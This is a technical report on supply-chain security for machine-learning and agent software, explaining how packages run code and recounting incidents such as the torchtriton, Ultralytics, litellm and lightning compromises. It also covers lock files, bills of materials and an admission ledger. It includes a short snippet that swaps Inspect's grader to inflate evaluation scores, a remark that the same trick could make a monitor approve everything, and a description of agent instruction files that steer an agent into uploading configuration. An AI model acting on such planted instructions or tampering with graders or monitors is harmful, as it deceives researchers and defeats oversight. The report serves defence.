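# Admitting outside packages, models and datasets into safety-relevant machine-learning and agent software

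## What comes in from outside and when it can run

Most programs consist largely of code that their authors did not write. To send a web request or train a neural network, a programmer usually takes a package, which is ready-made code that somebody else maintains. Public services called registries distribute these packages. Python's registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript's is npm. Machine-learning projects also fetch models and datasets from Hugging Face. Strangers publish on all three services. They start 700 to 800 new projects a day on PyPI alone, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the 2026 attacks on two popular packages. One of those packages was litellm, a library that connects programs to many providers of language models.

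Machine-learning software takes in packages, model files and datasets from outside. Where a language model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling tools, the software also takes in those tools and files of written instructions. In this report, "artefact" means anything that comes in this way. A team has to decide which artefacts to let in, but quite often nobody does. PyPI estimated from download counts during the litellm attack that 40 to 50 per cent of all installs of that package fetched whatever version was newest. The estimate is rough because it rests on weekly averages, but even half that share would mean a great many machines running code that no one had chosen.

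### From "pip install" to the first run

Suppose a researcher uses Inspect, a free framework for evaluating language models from the UK government's AI Security Institute, to test whether a model can work out what another person falsely believes. The institute's guide, *Inspect*, uses this test as its introductory example, with a script of about fifteen lines.

The researcher begins by running `pip install inspect-ai`, which uses pip, Python's standard installer. In late September 2026 that command fetched version 0.3.271. The package page, UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), lists 41 direct dependencies, which are packages that Inspect's own code needs, such as numpy for arithmetic, httpx for web requests and boto3 for Amazon's cloud services. Many of these need further packages, which need others in turn. Packages installed only because another package needs them are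 called transitive dependencies. The researcher didn't request these by name and will probably never learn what most of them are called.

The command also doesn't always install the same versions. Of the 41 direct dependencies, ten have no version requirement and the rest set a minimum; only one also sets a maximum, so pip can install the newest release of nearly everything. Inspect itself had ten releases between 3 and 26 September. Its developers keep a lock file, which lists exact versions and a fingerprint for each file, for their own work on the framework, but pip doesn't use that list when somebody installs the finished package from PyPI.

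Next she needs a model. To use a commercial one, she installs the provider's client package and puts her API key in an environment variable. The provider uses this secret key to give her access and bill her, and any program she starts from that terminal can read it. To run a model on her own machine, she installs two large packages, torch and transformers, and the first run downloads a file of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced.

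The test questions are an artefact too. In Inspect, a dataset is typically a table with a column of inputs and a column of correct answers. She can write her own dataset or use one of the more than 200 ready-made evaluations in the package *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. That package has fifteen direct dependencies, including libraries for fetching datasets and other files from Hugging Face.

If she writes the script with a coding assistant, still more comes in. Inspect's package page gives coding agents the address of a text index to the documentation, and an agent that follows it reads outside text and acts on it. Assistants also start tool servers, small programs that offer an agent extra abilities through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An engineer at FutureSearch had a mostly unused server of this kind that needed litellm but did not specify a version. His code editor, Cursor,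 loaded the server automatically, without anyone typing an install command. It used uvx, a launcher that downloads a program's dependencies and runs the program in one step. uvx downloaded the newest litellm, which was malware and, by FutureSearch's timeline, had been on PyPI for six minutes.

### When outside code runs

pip can install a package from a wheel or a source distribution. A wheel is an archive of files already in their final form; under the wheel specification, *Binary distribution format*, an ordinary unzip tool is enough to install one. A source distribution holds the raw source, which pip has to build first. In the older style, described in the pip documentation, pip runs the package's own `setup.py`, an ordinary Python program. In the newer style, pip calls a build tool that the package specifies. Both styles run code chosen by the package author on the installing machine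 before anyone imports the package. The newer style uses an isolated build environment, but this is not a sandbox. The build code can read the user's files just as `setup.py` can, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*. Even `pip download`, which should only fetch a file, ran `setup.py` in the demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Malicious Python Packages and Code Execution via pip download*.

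It is harder to say how exposed this leaves people. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Christopher Ariza reported at the PyTexas conference in 2026 that 454 of the top 1,000 PyPI packages still ship a `setup.py`. But pip normally installs a wheel when a suitable one exists, and a team can set it to accept only wheels, so many of those files will never run on a user's machine.

Programmers expect a package's code to run when they import it. When a script imports a module, Python executes all of the module's top-level code, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15*. Two malicious releases of lightning, a library for training neural networks, exploited this in April 2026. Importing the package started a background thread that ran the payload, and the import then returned normally. Version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client package for the model provider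 Mistral, also carried code that ran on import on Linux, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package*. Python 3.15, released in October 2026, lets programmers mark an import as lazy, so that the module's code runs only when the program first uses it. This makes large programs start faster but does little for security, since people mostly import packages to use them, and the code then runs anyway.

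A package can also run code whenever Python starts, which is much less widely known. At startup Python loads a module called `site`, which searches the directory where pip puts packages for files ending in `.pth`. These files are meant to list further directories where Python should look for modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`, "regardless of whether a particular module is actually going to be used", according to the *site* page of the Python documentation. Python then tries to import two modules named `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`, which exist for an administrator's or a user's own settings. A package that installs a file with one of those names where Python will find it can therefore run code at startup too.

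The litellm malware that hit FutureSearch used a `.pth` file and was discovered quickly because of a bug. The file launched a second Python process, which read the same file as it started and launched another, until about 11,000 processes had brought the laptop to a halt. PyPI wrote that the malware "ran on install", whereas FutureSearch described it as running at every start of Python. FutureSearch's description is more exact for this release, because installing put the file in place and the next Python process ran it. uvx starts a program as soon as it has fetched it, so with uvx the malware runs almost immediately after installation.

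Python's developers have begun to close this route. Python 3.15 deprecates the `import` lines, and from 3.18 Python will ignore them. A `.start` file replaces them, specifying a function in an installed package for Python to call at startup. In *PEP 829*, which proposed the change, Warsaw (2026) argued that functions inside modules are easier to audit than loose lines of code, but conceded that a malicious package can still run code this way. When the Python Steering Council accepted the proposal in the *PEP 829* discussion thread, it agreed that the change does little to alter the wider threat. Somebody auditing a suspect machine can start Python with the option `-S`, which skips all of these startup files. But the option also leaves installed packages off Python's search path, so our researcher could not simply run her evaluation with it.

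Files that look like data can also contain code. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. The *pickle* page of the Python documentation warns that a maliciously constructed pickle can execute arbitrary code while Python loads it. Loading JSON, a plain text format, does not in itself carry this risk.

### Artefacts that run nothing

A file of bare weights is a list of numbers and a plain-text dataset is a table, so neither runs code. But somebody who swaps the weights makes the researcher measure a different model from the one in her report, and editing a dataset's answer column changes every model's score. In one of Inspect's sample questions, Hannah moves a sweater from the bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. If somebody changed the stored answer from "pantry" to "bucket", the grader would mark a correct response wrong.

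Instruction files for agents belong here as well. If a file tells the reader to upload a configuration file to some address, an agent with terminal access may do it, although the same text is harmless when opened in a text editor.

### What makes code safety-relevant

Code is safety-relevant if it holds credentials, produces evaluation results that other people rely on, or monitors or restricts a model. The researcher's script already meets the first condition, and it will meet the second as soon as she publishes. The gateway litellm is an extreme case of the first. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product, pointed out in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that such a gateway is designed to hold the keys to all the providers an organisation uses. The package guardrails-ai, which developers use to check what goes into and comes out of a language model, meets the third condition.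 An attacker published a malicious version on 11 May 2026, according to *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of vulnerabilities.

Theft of keys is the obvious danger, because any module in a Python process can read that process's environment variables. But the same access is enough to falsify a result. Python puts no walls between the modules in a process: they share memory, and any of them can replace a function in any other. Inspect's example relies on a scorer called `model_graded_fact`, which decides whether an answer is right. A hostile package that runs before the researcher's script needs only this, plus a function of its own:

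```python
import inspect_ai.scorer
inspect_ai.scorer.model_graded_fact = generous_scorer
```

When her script then imports `model_graded_fact`, it gets the substitute, which might mark one in ten wrong answers as correct. The evaluation log won't reveal the substitution, because the same process writes the log and will record the substitute's verdicts as genuine. A similar replacement in a monitoring tool could make it approve everything.

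The litellm and lightning payloads stole credentials and are not reported to have changed any scores. Judging from how Python works, tampering with a score would have required no more access than the thefts did. It would also be harder to notice, because a score that is four points too high looks like an ordinary score, whereas a stolen key tends to show up eventually in a bill or an access log.

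### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The usual kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long however large the file is. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. So if a team records a file's hash in March and the file it downloads in June has the same hash, the two files are the same. With the `--require-hashes` option, pip enforces this check by rejecting any file whose hash does not match the team's list.

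A matching hash doesn't show who made a file or whether the file was safe to begin with. If someone had copied the malicious litellm package's hash from PyPI on the morning of the attack, the malware would have passed the check.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. She uses the private key and the file's hash to compute a value that nobody without that key could feasibly produce, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the private key signed exactly these bytes. That could have been a thief, and showing that the key belongs to a particular person takes separate evidence. An honest signer can also sign a file without knowing what is in it.

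The Python documentation suggests using HMAC, a method related to digital signatures, for pickles. The maker and the checker of the file share one secret key. A team can use HMAC to check whether anyone has altered its own saved files, but it doesn't help with pickles from strangers.

### Gates, and three ways to build them

An admission gate is a check that an artefact must pass before a codebase, or the machines that build it, may use it. A gate can be a colleague who approves each new dependency, a rule in the installer, or a private copy of the registry that serves only vetted versions. To stop harmful code, a gate has to cover the route by which the code arrives and act before it runs. A scan of installed packages comes too late for a `setup.py`, and a check at import comes too late for a `.pth` file, because both have already run by then. A model file in pickle format must pass the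 gate before anyone loads it. A gate on manual installs would not have checked the tool server's code at FutureSearch, because the editor fetched it automatically.

There are three main ways to decide what to admit. The first is to verify origin, admitting an artefact only on good evidence of who built it, from what source and by what process. The second is to inspect the artefact itself, or to hold back new releases until other people have had time to find problems in them. The third is to depend on less, which in its strict form means importing nothing beyond the standard library (the modules that ship with the language).

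litellm's own developers benefited from a mild version of the third approach in May 2026, when the malicious mistralai appeared. As they explained in LiteLLM's *Security Update*, their library calls Mistral's service directly over the web and never imports Mistral's package, so the malware had no way to run there. The calls go through httpx, which is somebody else's package too.

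## How these supplies have been attacked

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that nobody was using yet. In other attacks, like the one on litellm, somebody adds malicious code to a package that many people already use. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), most of the malicious new packages reach far fewer people than a targeted attack on an established project.

### Look-alike names

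Attackers who publish a new package usually rely on typosquatting, which means registering a name one typo away from a popular package's name. They need to control only that name, on a registry open to everyone. Suppose our researcher types `pip install inpsect-ai`. Pip reports an error if nobody has registered that name, but if an attacker has, pip installs the attacker's package, and its code may run before she notices the mistake.

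Hashes don't catch a mistyped package name, because a lock file that lists the wrong package also holds that package's hash. The missing check is on the name itself, which could be compared with a list of approved names or reviewed by a colleague before it enters the project. Coding assistants can also introduce wrong names, since they sometimes invent package names that an attacker can register.

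### A public package in place of a private one

In December 2022, an attack on PyTorch succeeded without anyone mistyping a package name. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, and PyTorch distributed both the builds and the package from its own index. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under it.

When users installed a PyTorch nightly build with pip, it also fetched "torchtriton" as a dependency. Both PyTorch's own package index and PyPI had a package with that name, and PyPI took precedence, as PyTorch explained in its notice of 31 December 2022. Anyone who installed a Linux nightly through pip between 25 and 30 December therefore got the package a stranger had uploaded to PyPI.

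The package contained a malicious program that ran when code imported the `triton` module, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program collected the user's environment variables, the list of accounts on the machine, the Git settings, the SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It then sent this data out disguised as DNS queries, which computers use to look up network addresses and which firewalls commonly let through.

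Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. No victim could verify the deletion, so replacing the keys was still the sensible course.

This attack, known as dependency confusion, worked because nothing tied the name torchtriton to PyTorch's own index. A lock file with the genuine package's hash would have made the install fail, but people who install nightly builds usually want the newest versions. PyTorch switched to a dependency named pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Any company that mixes private and public packages has the same problem and can protect itself in the same way, or by configuring its installer to fetch each package from a specified index.

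### A hijacked release pipeline

Many projects now keep their source on GitHub and use its automation service, GitHub Actions, to build and publish each release instead of uploading it by hand. An attacker who can tamper with this automation can publish malware without learning a password.

In December 2024, an attacker took control of the pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular AI library. Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* relays that the attacker got in through a script injection weakness that someone had already reported. In a script injection, the attacker writes a command into text that an automated job will paste into its own command line. That text can be the title of a pull request, a proposed change to the source that any outsider can submit.

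With this access, the attacker poisoned the build cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files between jobs to save time. The source on GitHub stayed clean, but the project's pipeline used the poisoned cache to build the next release, version 8.3.41, and published it on 4 December. The project removed it the next morning, but version 8.3.42, released a few hours later, was also malicious, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

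Both versions downloaded XMRig, a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Gooding (2024) recounts in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that one user reported the processor running at 100 per cent, and others noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. A payload that only copied credentials would not have caused such a noticeable load on the processor.

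On 7 December the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time by uploading them directly to PyPI with a permanent token. Ultralytics had adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a named workflow a short-lived credential for each release, but nobody had revoked the older token, and the workflow still had access to it.

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) attributes all four releases to the project's own workflow. PyPI's account is better supported, because its staff could check the attestations, which are signed statements of how a release came to be published. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had attestations from that workflow. The two later releases had none, and the source repository showed no matching activity.

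The same package therefore needed different checks within one week. An installer that required an attestation would have rejected version 8.3.45 but accepted 8.3.41, whose attestation was true. Comparing 8.3.41 with its source code would have exposed it. PyPI wrote at the time that tools had not yet begun using attestations to decide what to install.

### Stolen tokens: Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx

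A permanent publishing token is a secret string that lets anyone who has it upload releases to PyPI in a project's name, from any machine, until somebody revokes it. In March 2026, attackers used credentials stolen from one project to break into others.

The chain began with Trivy, Aqua Security's free tool for scanning software for security problems. According to Aqua Security's *Update* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced some but not all of its credentials. In *20 Days Later* (2026), BoostSecurity judged it highly likely that the attackers used the same token to get back in.

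The attackers came back on 19 March and used a service account called aqua-bot to make Trivy's release automation publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, the component that projects use to run Trivy in GitHub workflows. Workflows usually refer to such a component by a version tag, which is a label on a commit (a saved state of the source). Anyone with sufficient access can move the tag to another commit. The attackers moved 76 of 77 tags by Aqua's main count, or 75 of 76 by BoostSecurity's, so projects that had settled on one version years earlier and changed nothing since were now running the attackers' code.

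For each tag, the attackers took Trivy's latest code, replaced one script, and copied the author, dates and message of the commit the tag had pointed to before. Roughly the first half of the new 204-line script stole credentials, partly by reading them from the memory of the process that ran the job. The second half was the ordinary scan, so users saw the output they expected. Hardly anyone studies a tag's history before each run, but doing so would have shown that the forged commits lacked the GitHub signature the originals had, and that a commit dated 2021 could have a parent from March 2026.

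GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers moved the tags first and then published immutable releases, which locked in the malicious state. It advises referring to a component by its full commit hash, which nobody can redirect. Aqua's own commercial product was not affected because it adopts code from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

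LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explained in *Security Townhall Updates* how this exposed them. Their pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning its version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the permanent credentials for publishing releases, including the one for PyPI, as ordinary environment variables. When the compromised Trivy ran as the scanning step, it could therefore read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

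Version 1.82.7 of litellm appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. The attackers had uploaded both directly, bypassing the project's pipeline, and the developers found no malicious code in the main branch of their source. In 1.82.7 the payload was in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway, so it would normally run only when something loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added the `.pth` file, which could run without `proxy_server.py` being loaded, and a bug in it exposed the attack at FutureSearch. The malware sent the data it stole to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company.

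LiteLLM first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia and Jaff still describe the Trivy explanation as their current understanding, while PyPI states it as fact. The explanation fits the timing, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts it.

LiteLLM could probably have prevented the attack by pinning Trivy to a verified version. Publishing from a separate environment would probably have worked too, because there would have been no PyPI token for the scanner to steal. For litellm's users, the simplest protection was a lock file made before 24 March. The official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was also safe because it installs pinned versions of its dependencies. Checking attestations would have helped little, since the project adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. Comparing the package with its source would have worked.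 LiteLLM's developers later did this for releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, and all of them matched.

The next target was Telnyx, whose Python package lets programs use the company's voice and messaging services. According to Telnyx's notice (2026), a malicious version 4.87.1 appeared on PyPI at 03:51 UTC on 27 March, and 4.87.2 followed soon after. The attackers had again used stolen PyPI credentials and bypassed the project's release pipeline, according to GitLab's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026). They hid the payload in a WAV sound file. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3* records that a typing error in 4.87.1 kept the malicious code from starting automatically. This may be why the attackers released a second version so quickly.

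It is less clear how the attackers got Telnyx's token. PyPI traces both packages to tokens exposed through Trivy, but Telnyx wrote that it was still investigating. The malware used an encryption key already linked to a group called TeamPCP, whose name also appears in the Trivy malware. That is good evidence of a common author, but it doesn't show where the token came from. The attackers could also have stolen it from a machine that had installed the malicious litellm three days earlier. PyPI describes this pattern, in which malware in one package steals the tokens used to publish the next.

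### xinference and Lightning

The next two cases came in April and are harder to reconstruct. Xinference is a framework for running language models on one's own servers. On 22 April, attackers published three malicious versions of it, 2.6.0 to 2.6.2. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026), a malicious pull request had earlier extracted sensitive data from the machine that runs the project's automated jobs. OX Security's *Xinference allegedly hacked by TeamPCP malicious package in PyPI* (2026) traced the payload to a commit made early on 22 April by XprobeBot, an automated account. Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*, regarded the way the attackers published the versions as unconfirmed.

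The payload ran on import, from the package's `__init__.py`, and searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys and passwords. The maintainers withdrew the versions after users reported suspicious behaviour. If OX Security is right about the commit, the malicious code was in the project's source as well as in the package. Comparing the two would then have found no difference, although the same check would have exposed the malicious litellm.

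Nobody has established who was behind the xinference attack. The decoded payload begins with the comment `# hacked by teampcp`, and its list of targets resembles that of the earlier malware. But TeamPCP denied involvement and blamed a copycat. The group was willing to claim attacks publicly, and it claimed another one the same day, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. The technical evidence linking TeamPCP to this attack is also weaker than for Telnyx. The litellm and telnyx malware encrypted stolen data with a public key, so a copycat who reused that key could not have read the data without the matching private key. The xinference malware sent stolen data unencrypted, so there is no key to compare, and anyone could have copied the comment.

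The attack that TeamPCP did claim that day repeated the Trivy pattern. The attackers put malicious code into the Docker image of KICS, a security scanner from the company Checkmarx. An automatic update tool at the password-manager company Bitwarden pulled the newest KICS image into its pipeline, and by that evening a malicious release of Bitwarden's command-line program was out.

On 30 April attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of lightning. The import trick described earlier started a downloader, which fetched Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run an 11-megabyte credential stealer. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) says the attackers most likely chose this roundabout design because they were reusing a JavaScript payload from recent attacks on npm.

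The developers tagged version 2.6.2 on 19 March, but the publishing step failed and the release did not reach PyPI. On 20 April somebody reported it missing. When 2.6.2 later appeared there, it must have looked like the overdue release. Version 2.6.3 had no tag, no GitHub release and no workflow run.

Snyk concludes that the attackers almost certainly used the permanent PyPI token stored in the project's GitHub secrets. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* adds that the uploads came from a different version of Python than the project's own, and without the two sibling packages that the genuine workflow always publishes at the same time. Safety accepts that someone used valid credentials outside the normal pipeline, but points out that a token leak, a hijacked account or a compromised workstation would all leave these traces. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces the advisory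 from Lightning AI, which maintains the package. The company was still investigating the cause when it last updated the advisory on 12 May.

That record lists the affected package as pytorch-lightning, an older package that Snyk says was clean. A gate whose scanner matched names against this record alone would flag the wrong package and admit the malicious one.

Four warnings appeared on the project's GitHub page within an hour, three of them from Peter van der Zee, an engineer at the security company Socket. A service account named pl-ghost closed each within minutes, probably because the attackers controlled it. The malware could also write to its victims' repositories under the name of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The files it added included `.claude/settings.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json`, which configure a coding assistant and a code editor.

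The malicious lightning package also seems to have spread as a transitive dependency. On the same day, attackers used a developer's stolen credentials to publish a malicious intercom-client on npm, according to OSV's *GHSA-54pg-9963-v8vg*. Intercom traced its breach to a local install of pyannote-audio, which had brought in lightning, according to VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*. VPN Central was relaying Socket's account, so the evidence for this link is second-hand. If this is right, a package that Intercom's developer had not chosen led to malware in another language's registry within hours.

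### Other ways in

Attackers can also deceive a package's maintainer, or the maintainer can be the attacker. In March 2026, attackers used social engineering to take over the account of a maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published versions with a malicious dependency. Google attributes the operation to a North Korean group. In November 2024, PyPI found that the maintainer of aiocpa, a Python package, had added disguised code that sent users' credentials to a Telegram bot. Evidence of origin does not protect against a malicious maintainer, because the publisher is genuine.

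Attackers can exploit model files in similar ways, and not only through pickle. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-76841*, xinference before version 2.12.0 could run Python code specified in a configuration file inside a model's directory. This is a vulnerability, not a known attack. Attackers can also plant data, like the altered answer about Hannah's sweater, or alter agents' instruction files without including any code.

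The gates in the table are the ones meant for each route, and some of them serve for several.

| Artefact | Entry point | Incident or example | Gate meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Look-alike name on a public registry | Most malware in new PyPI packages | Approval of each new name before installation |
| Package | Public package with a private package's name | torchtriton, December 2022 | A fixed index for each name; a lock file with hashes |
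| Package | Hijacked release pipeline | Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, December 2024 | Comparison with the source; a waiting period for new releases |
| Package | Stolen publishing token | litellm and telnyx, March 2026; probably lightning, April 2026 | Required attestations, where the project makes them; a waiting period |
| Package | Maintainer's account taken over | axios, March 2026 | A waiting period; inspection of what changed |
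| Package | Malicious maintainer | aiocpa, November 2024 | Inspection of what changed |
| Build tool | Version tag moved to malicious code | trivy-action, March 2026 | Reference by full commit hash |
| Model file | Code in a pickle or in the model's directory | Flaw in xinference before 2.12.0 | Formats that cannot hold code; a ban on running code supplied with a model |
| Dataset | Planted or altered records | Changed answer to the sweater question (hypothetical) | A recorded hash; checks on the contents |
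| Agent tool or instruction file | Tool fetched automatically; settings added to a repository | FutureSearch's tool server, March 2026; files written by the lightning malware, April 2026 | Fixed tool versions; human review of new tools and settings |

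## The records that every approach relies on

Most of these gates depend on records that a team made earlier. Pip can reject a swapped file only if somebody recorded the right hash beforehand, and a colleague needs an existing list to check a new package name against. After an attack, the team also needs its records to work out which machines ran the malware.

### Lock files

A lock file fixes which files an installer will accept. The volunteers of the Python Packaging Authority, or PyPA, maintain pip and the standards around it. PyPA's *pylock.toml Specification* defines a common format for lock files, and its example includes attrs, a small package that helps programmers write classes. Without the download address and the upload time, the entry for the attrs 25.1.0 wheel looks like this:

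```toml
name = 'attrs-25.1.0-py3-none-any.whl'
size = 63152    # in bytes
hashes = {sha256 = 'c75a69e28a550a7e93789579c22aa26b0f5b83b75dc4e08fe092980051e1090a'}
```

The installer downloads the file, compares its size and hash with the entry, and installs it only if both match. The word "any" in the file name means one file works on every operating system. Numpy contains compiled code and needs a different file for each system, so the same example lists two numpy wheels, one for Windows and one for Linux, each with its own hash.

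Many projects use an older format, a file called `requirements.txt` with a hash after each version number. If any line has a hash, pip by default requires one for every package, including transitive dependencies. pip's *Secure installs* explains that an attacker could otherwise get in through any package that lacked a hash. PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, which pip uses to catch damaged downloads. That hash doesn't satisfy the requirement, because anyone who could replace the file on the server could probably replace its hash too.

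People often use `pip freeze` for the same purpose. It prints the name and version of every installed package, but PyPI warns that its output is not a lock file because it contains no hashes. When installing from that output, pip will accept whatever file the index serves as attrs 25.1.0. The command also describes an environment that already exists, so if that environment contains malware, `pip freeze` will pin it too.

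Lock files get long. In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) ran pip's new `pip lock` command on two packages and got a 519-line file. According to the command's manual page, pip's developers guarantee such a file only for the Python version and platform used to create it, so a team whose researchers use Macs and whose servers run Linux may need more than one.

A build log from OpenWrt, a project that makes software for routers, records a hash mismatch. The build needed version 25.0 of a package called packaging. Pip expected a hash beginning 29572ef2 but computed one beginning d443872c, so it stopped and warned that someone might have tampered with the file. Pip prints the same message for a damaged file, and damage is at least as likely as an attack here because the file came from a local cache. It is safer to delete the cached copy and download the file again, and to find out what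 changed if the hashes still differ. Pasting the new hash into the list would clear the error but let the unknown file in.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March 2026 attack because its dependencies were pinned. LiteLLM doesn't say whether the pins included hashes, but version numbers alone would have been enough, since the malware was released under new version numbers.

In the next attack, on 21 October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM's release pipeline and pushed a malicious version 1.107.0 to both PyPI and the Docker registry, as *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reported the same day. Earlier versions were unaffected. Anyone who fetched the Docker image by a hash recorded the week before would have kept getting the old, clean one, but anyone who asked for the newest image could have received the malware.

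### Bills of materials

Lock files serve the people who build software. Their customers usually receive only the finished product and need another way to find out whether it contains litellm. They can check a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the product's components.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US government's cybersecurity agency and partners in other countries, replaces a 2021 list of recommended fields. The older list included each component's name, version and producer. The new one adds each component's hash and licence, a signature from whoever made the bill, and the stage at which they made it. Recording the stage would have mattered in the Ultralytics attack, because the malicious code entered during the build. A bill made from the source would have described different software from the package that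 people installed.

Models and datasets need fields that ordinary packages don't have. CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP, covers machine-learning models, and Ecma International adopted its version 1.7 as an international standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). In this format, a model can have a "model card", which typically lists its training parameters, training datasets and performance figures. According to the documentation of SBoM, a software library that implements CycloneDX, only components of the type "machine-learning-model" may have one.

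The Linux Foundation's format, SPDX, gained separate AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0, released in 2024. The AI profile has fields for the type of model, its hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose for training), its limitations and its energy use. The dataset profile covers how people collected and processed the data, its size, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. SPDX can also link a model to a dataset it was "trained on".

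These formats define how to record such facts, but not which ones a buyer should expect. *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) recommends fields in seven clusters: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The fields for each model include its producer, version, licence, a hash of the weights or model file, and its lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The system cluster also covers outside services that the system contacts. The list is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggested in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

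Our researcher can't fill in the hash field for a commercial model she tests over the web, because she has no weights to hash. She can record the model's name and the date, but her bill of materials would look the same if the provider changed the model behind that name. Even if she has the weights, she can't use them to confirm that the producer listed the training data honestly. A bill also normally covers only what ends up in the product. Attackers used Trivy to get into LiteLLM's release process, but Trivy was not a component of litellm, so an accurate list of litellm's contents would have left it out.

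European law requires only a shallow bill of materials. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. Under the Act, the bill must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies. If a company sold a product built on Inspect, a single line for inspect-ai could meet that minimum while omitting all 41 of Inspect's direct dependencies. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the bill. The Act's main duties, including the duty to produce the bill, apply from 11 December 2027, while the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026.

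CISA justifies its longer list partly by citing wider adoption of bills of materials since 2021. That adoption supports the case for asking suppliers for a bill, but it doesn't show how many products have a complete one. The G7 list for AI systems dates only from May 2026, so a team can expect to fill in many of the model and dataset fields itself.

### An admission ledger

Lock files and bills of materials do not normally show who decided to admit a component, or why. A team can record this in an admission ledger, an append-only file with an entry for each decision. If someone later changes a decision, they add a new entry that refers to the old one.

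The table shows three sample entries. The attrs version, hash and licence are real, and the rest is invented for illustration.

| Field | Package | Model | Dataset snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | PyPI, attrs | Hugging Face, example-lab/small-judge | Hugging Face, example-lab/false-belief |
| Version | 25.1.0 | Commit 4be19c… | Commit 77d02a… |
| SHA-256 | c75a69e2… | 5d90f1…, for the weights file | 0c3e88…, for a list of the hashes of three files |
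| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | CC BY 4.0 |
| Evidence seen | Attestation from the project's own workflow; nobody read the code | File format cannot hold code; no test for hidden behaviour | A colleague checked 40 of 600 answers by hand |
| Decision | Admit | Admit for grading only | Admit for evaluation, not for training |
| Person | J. Abel | T. Moran | T. Moran |
| Expires | 1 April 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |

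The evidence field should include the checks that nobody did. "Nobody read the code" is embarrassing to write down, but six months later it is more useful than a ticked box marked "reviewed". After the expiry date, the gate blocks the artefact until somebody reviews and renews the decision.

No one will write entries for 519 lines by hand, so a script can copy the names, versions and hashes from a lock file into the ledger, and one person can then decide on the whole set. The record is accurate as long as the entries show that this person approved a set and didn't examine each package.

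Dataset entries need the most care, because people tend to refer to a dataset by name alone, and publishers correct and extend datasets without changing the name. On Hugging Face, each saved state of a dataset has a commit identifier, and the entry should contain that identifier instead of the label for the newest version. For a dataset with several files, a script can hash each file, list the file names and hashes in alphabetical order by file name, and hash the list. Changing a single word in any file would then change the final hash.

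The team should also record in the entry which subset it used and which script cleaned it, because two teams can start from identical files and end up with different questions. Some datasets contain only the web addresses of the images or texts. A hash of such a dataset fixes only the addresses, and the owners of those pages can still change their contents. To have a real snapshot, the team must save and hash the downloaded contents.

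### Catching a rewrite

An ordinary file is append-only merely by agreement. Somebody who approved a bad package could open the ledger the next day and change "nobody read the code" to "read in full". A hash chain makes such a change detectable. For each record, the team computes

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

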